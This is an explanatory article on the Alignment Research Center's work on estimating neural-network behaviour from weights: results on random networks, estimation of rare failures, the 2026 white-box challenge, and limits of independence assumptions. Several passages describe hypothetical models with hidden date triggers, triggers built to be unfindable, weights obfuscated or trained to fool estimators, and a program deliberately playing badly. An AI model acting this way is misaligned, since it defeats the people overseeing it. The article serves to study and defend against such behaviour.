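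Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach a given accuracy, where n is the number of neurons per layer. The theorem applies when n is large and the required accuracy is high, and it covers networks whose activation functions are polynomials rather than ReLUs. In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. For networks with eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the most terms did worse than sampling.

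These figures count arithmetic operations. The current code spends most of its time on steps that account for few of those operations, and the researchers expect they can fix this.

This is an impressive result, but random networks are the most favourable case for a method that assumes independence, because their weights are independent. Training makes the weights depend on one another, and an explanation has to describe those dependencies. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, training was slightly less efficient than with ordinary samples. They suspect this is because their guarantees do not cover partly trained networks.

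### Failures too rare to sample

ARC's main practical reason for wanting better estimates is that some failures are too rare to appear in testing. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates in its input, but the model might notice other details that don't fit the new dates.

Hilton suggests randomising those details, such as the name of the president, so that a convincing combination sometimes occurs, even if very rarely. A good estimator could then detect the danger without an example of that combination. For instance, it might find that one neuron checks the president's name, two others check different details, and the model misbehaves if all three are active.

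In an early test on language models with one to four layers, Hilton's team estimated how often a model would predict a particular token, such as "tree". The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method based on the model's internals split the final activations from each sample into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part, treating the two as independent. It beat plain sampling but did worse than methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the token and then corrected the estimate for that selection.

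On real language models, a clever search worked better than this fairly shallow use of the internals. Hilton still doubts that search can find every trigger, because someone could design one that is as hard to find as the input that produces a given cryptographic hash.

Cumulant propagation did better on random networks. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often an output would exceed a threshold, with about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Their method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, around two in a million.

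### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest that ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched in 2026 to improve these methods. The networks still have random weights but are much deeper. jamesrahenry gives their size as 32 layers of 256 neurons and the prizes as more than $150,000. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that the existing methods break down as networks get deeper, and calls the ultimate goal of handling trained networks "remarkably hard".

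ARC has also matched sampling on several other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. It has made much less progress on problems with structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced his return as ARC's executive director. He told a reader that ARC "can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He presumably meant explaining them with a general method, since researchers have analysed the two smallest by hand.

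The reader replied that he had already solved the 432-parameter network with a tool that computes its accuracy directly from the weights. According to an AI-written summary, the tool's result of 0.953019 exactly matched the sampled accuracy. A sampled accuracy is reliable to six decimal places only after tens of billions of runs, so an exact match suggests that the tool sorts the errors in the same samples instead of predicting them. ARC's challenge also requires comparing the tool's computation with that of sampling, which the summary doesn't do.

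### Wrong without warning

A heuristic estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of a problem. *A Mike's-Eye View* illustrates this with the task of estimating the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 has three prime factors (2 × 2 × 3), so it scores −1.

ARC's estimator assumes that the scores are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it counts any number it hasn't checked as zero. Suppose it checks 1,000 of a billion numbers and their scores add up to 40. Sampling would put the average at 0.04, while ARC's estimator would put it at 40 divided by a billion. If the assumptions are right, ARC's figure is much better, because the true average should be only about 0.00003 away from zero.

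If the assumptions were wrong and nearly every number scored +1, the true average would be close to 1. The estimator would still put it at about 0.001, even after checking a million numbers and finding +1 each time. This estimate lacks the safeguards of a sound verifier, which could only have given a bound that was too low, and of a statistical certificate from interventions, which has a known risk of error.

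ARC argues that whenever independence fails, there is a reason, and that the estimator would work if someone gave it that reason. In this example, the assumptions work well. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the scores cancel about as well as independent ones would, and a one-line assumption leads to the same estimate.

But researchers can't tell that the current explanation is inadequate just from knowing that a better one exists. They can compare an estimate with random samples, and a million scores of +1 would alert them to a problem. That check works for common behaviours but not for the rare failures that ARC most wants to estimate.

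### Networks that defeat the estimate

Assuming independence is riskier if someone may have designed the network to violate it. In the earlier example, treating three one-in-a-million conditions as independent gave an estimated disaster probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If all three depended on the same trigger, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

ARC recognises this danger and wants to divide a network into simple pieces that cannot "conspire". It also accepts that analysing the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone could scramble a network's weights in this way, there would be no hope of explaining the network from its weights alone.

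This is another reason ARC wants to watch training and record structure as it forms. That could work for a developer, but not for someone who receives only the finished weights. ARC also plans to train models to lower their estimated probability of catastrophe. Training could then favour models whose estimates are too low, much as it could favour outputs that fool a judge network. ARC therefore needs an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it, and it does not have one yet.

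The estimator also needs to know what inputs to expect, and nobody can work out from a network's weights how often people will ask it for homework help. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples. It argues that training may have shaped the model to fool us, but nothing has shaped the outside world to do so. ARC has done little concrete work on combining evidence from samples with evidence from the weights.

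### Explanations that nobody can read

*Competing with sampling* warns that an explanation may be as large and as incomprehensible to people as the network itself. *AlgZoo* acknowledges that "interpretability" may not be the right word for ARC's approach.

A reader asked Christiano what such an explanation of a chess program would be good for if nobody could find the rules of chess in it. He answered that it should predict how often the program beats another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games. If the program sometimes chose to play badly, the predicted chance of winning should fall in those positions, even though nothing in the explanation would identify the bad play as deliberate.

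This would be useful, but it changes what counts as a good explanation. Gross hopes people will eventually be able to read short proofs and learn from them. Under ARC's standard, an explanation could be perfect even if people learned nothing from it except the answers to their questions.

Another reader objected that nothing inside a model determines whether its behaviour serves people's intentions, since that depends on the context and on whose intentions matter. ARC has no worked-out answer, and *A Mike's-Eye View* describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of the agenda. Proofs have the same problem, because they also need a precise property.

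Christiano describes ARC's programme as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he puts the chance of that below 50%. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can do the organisation's work better than its staff. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.
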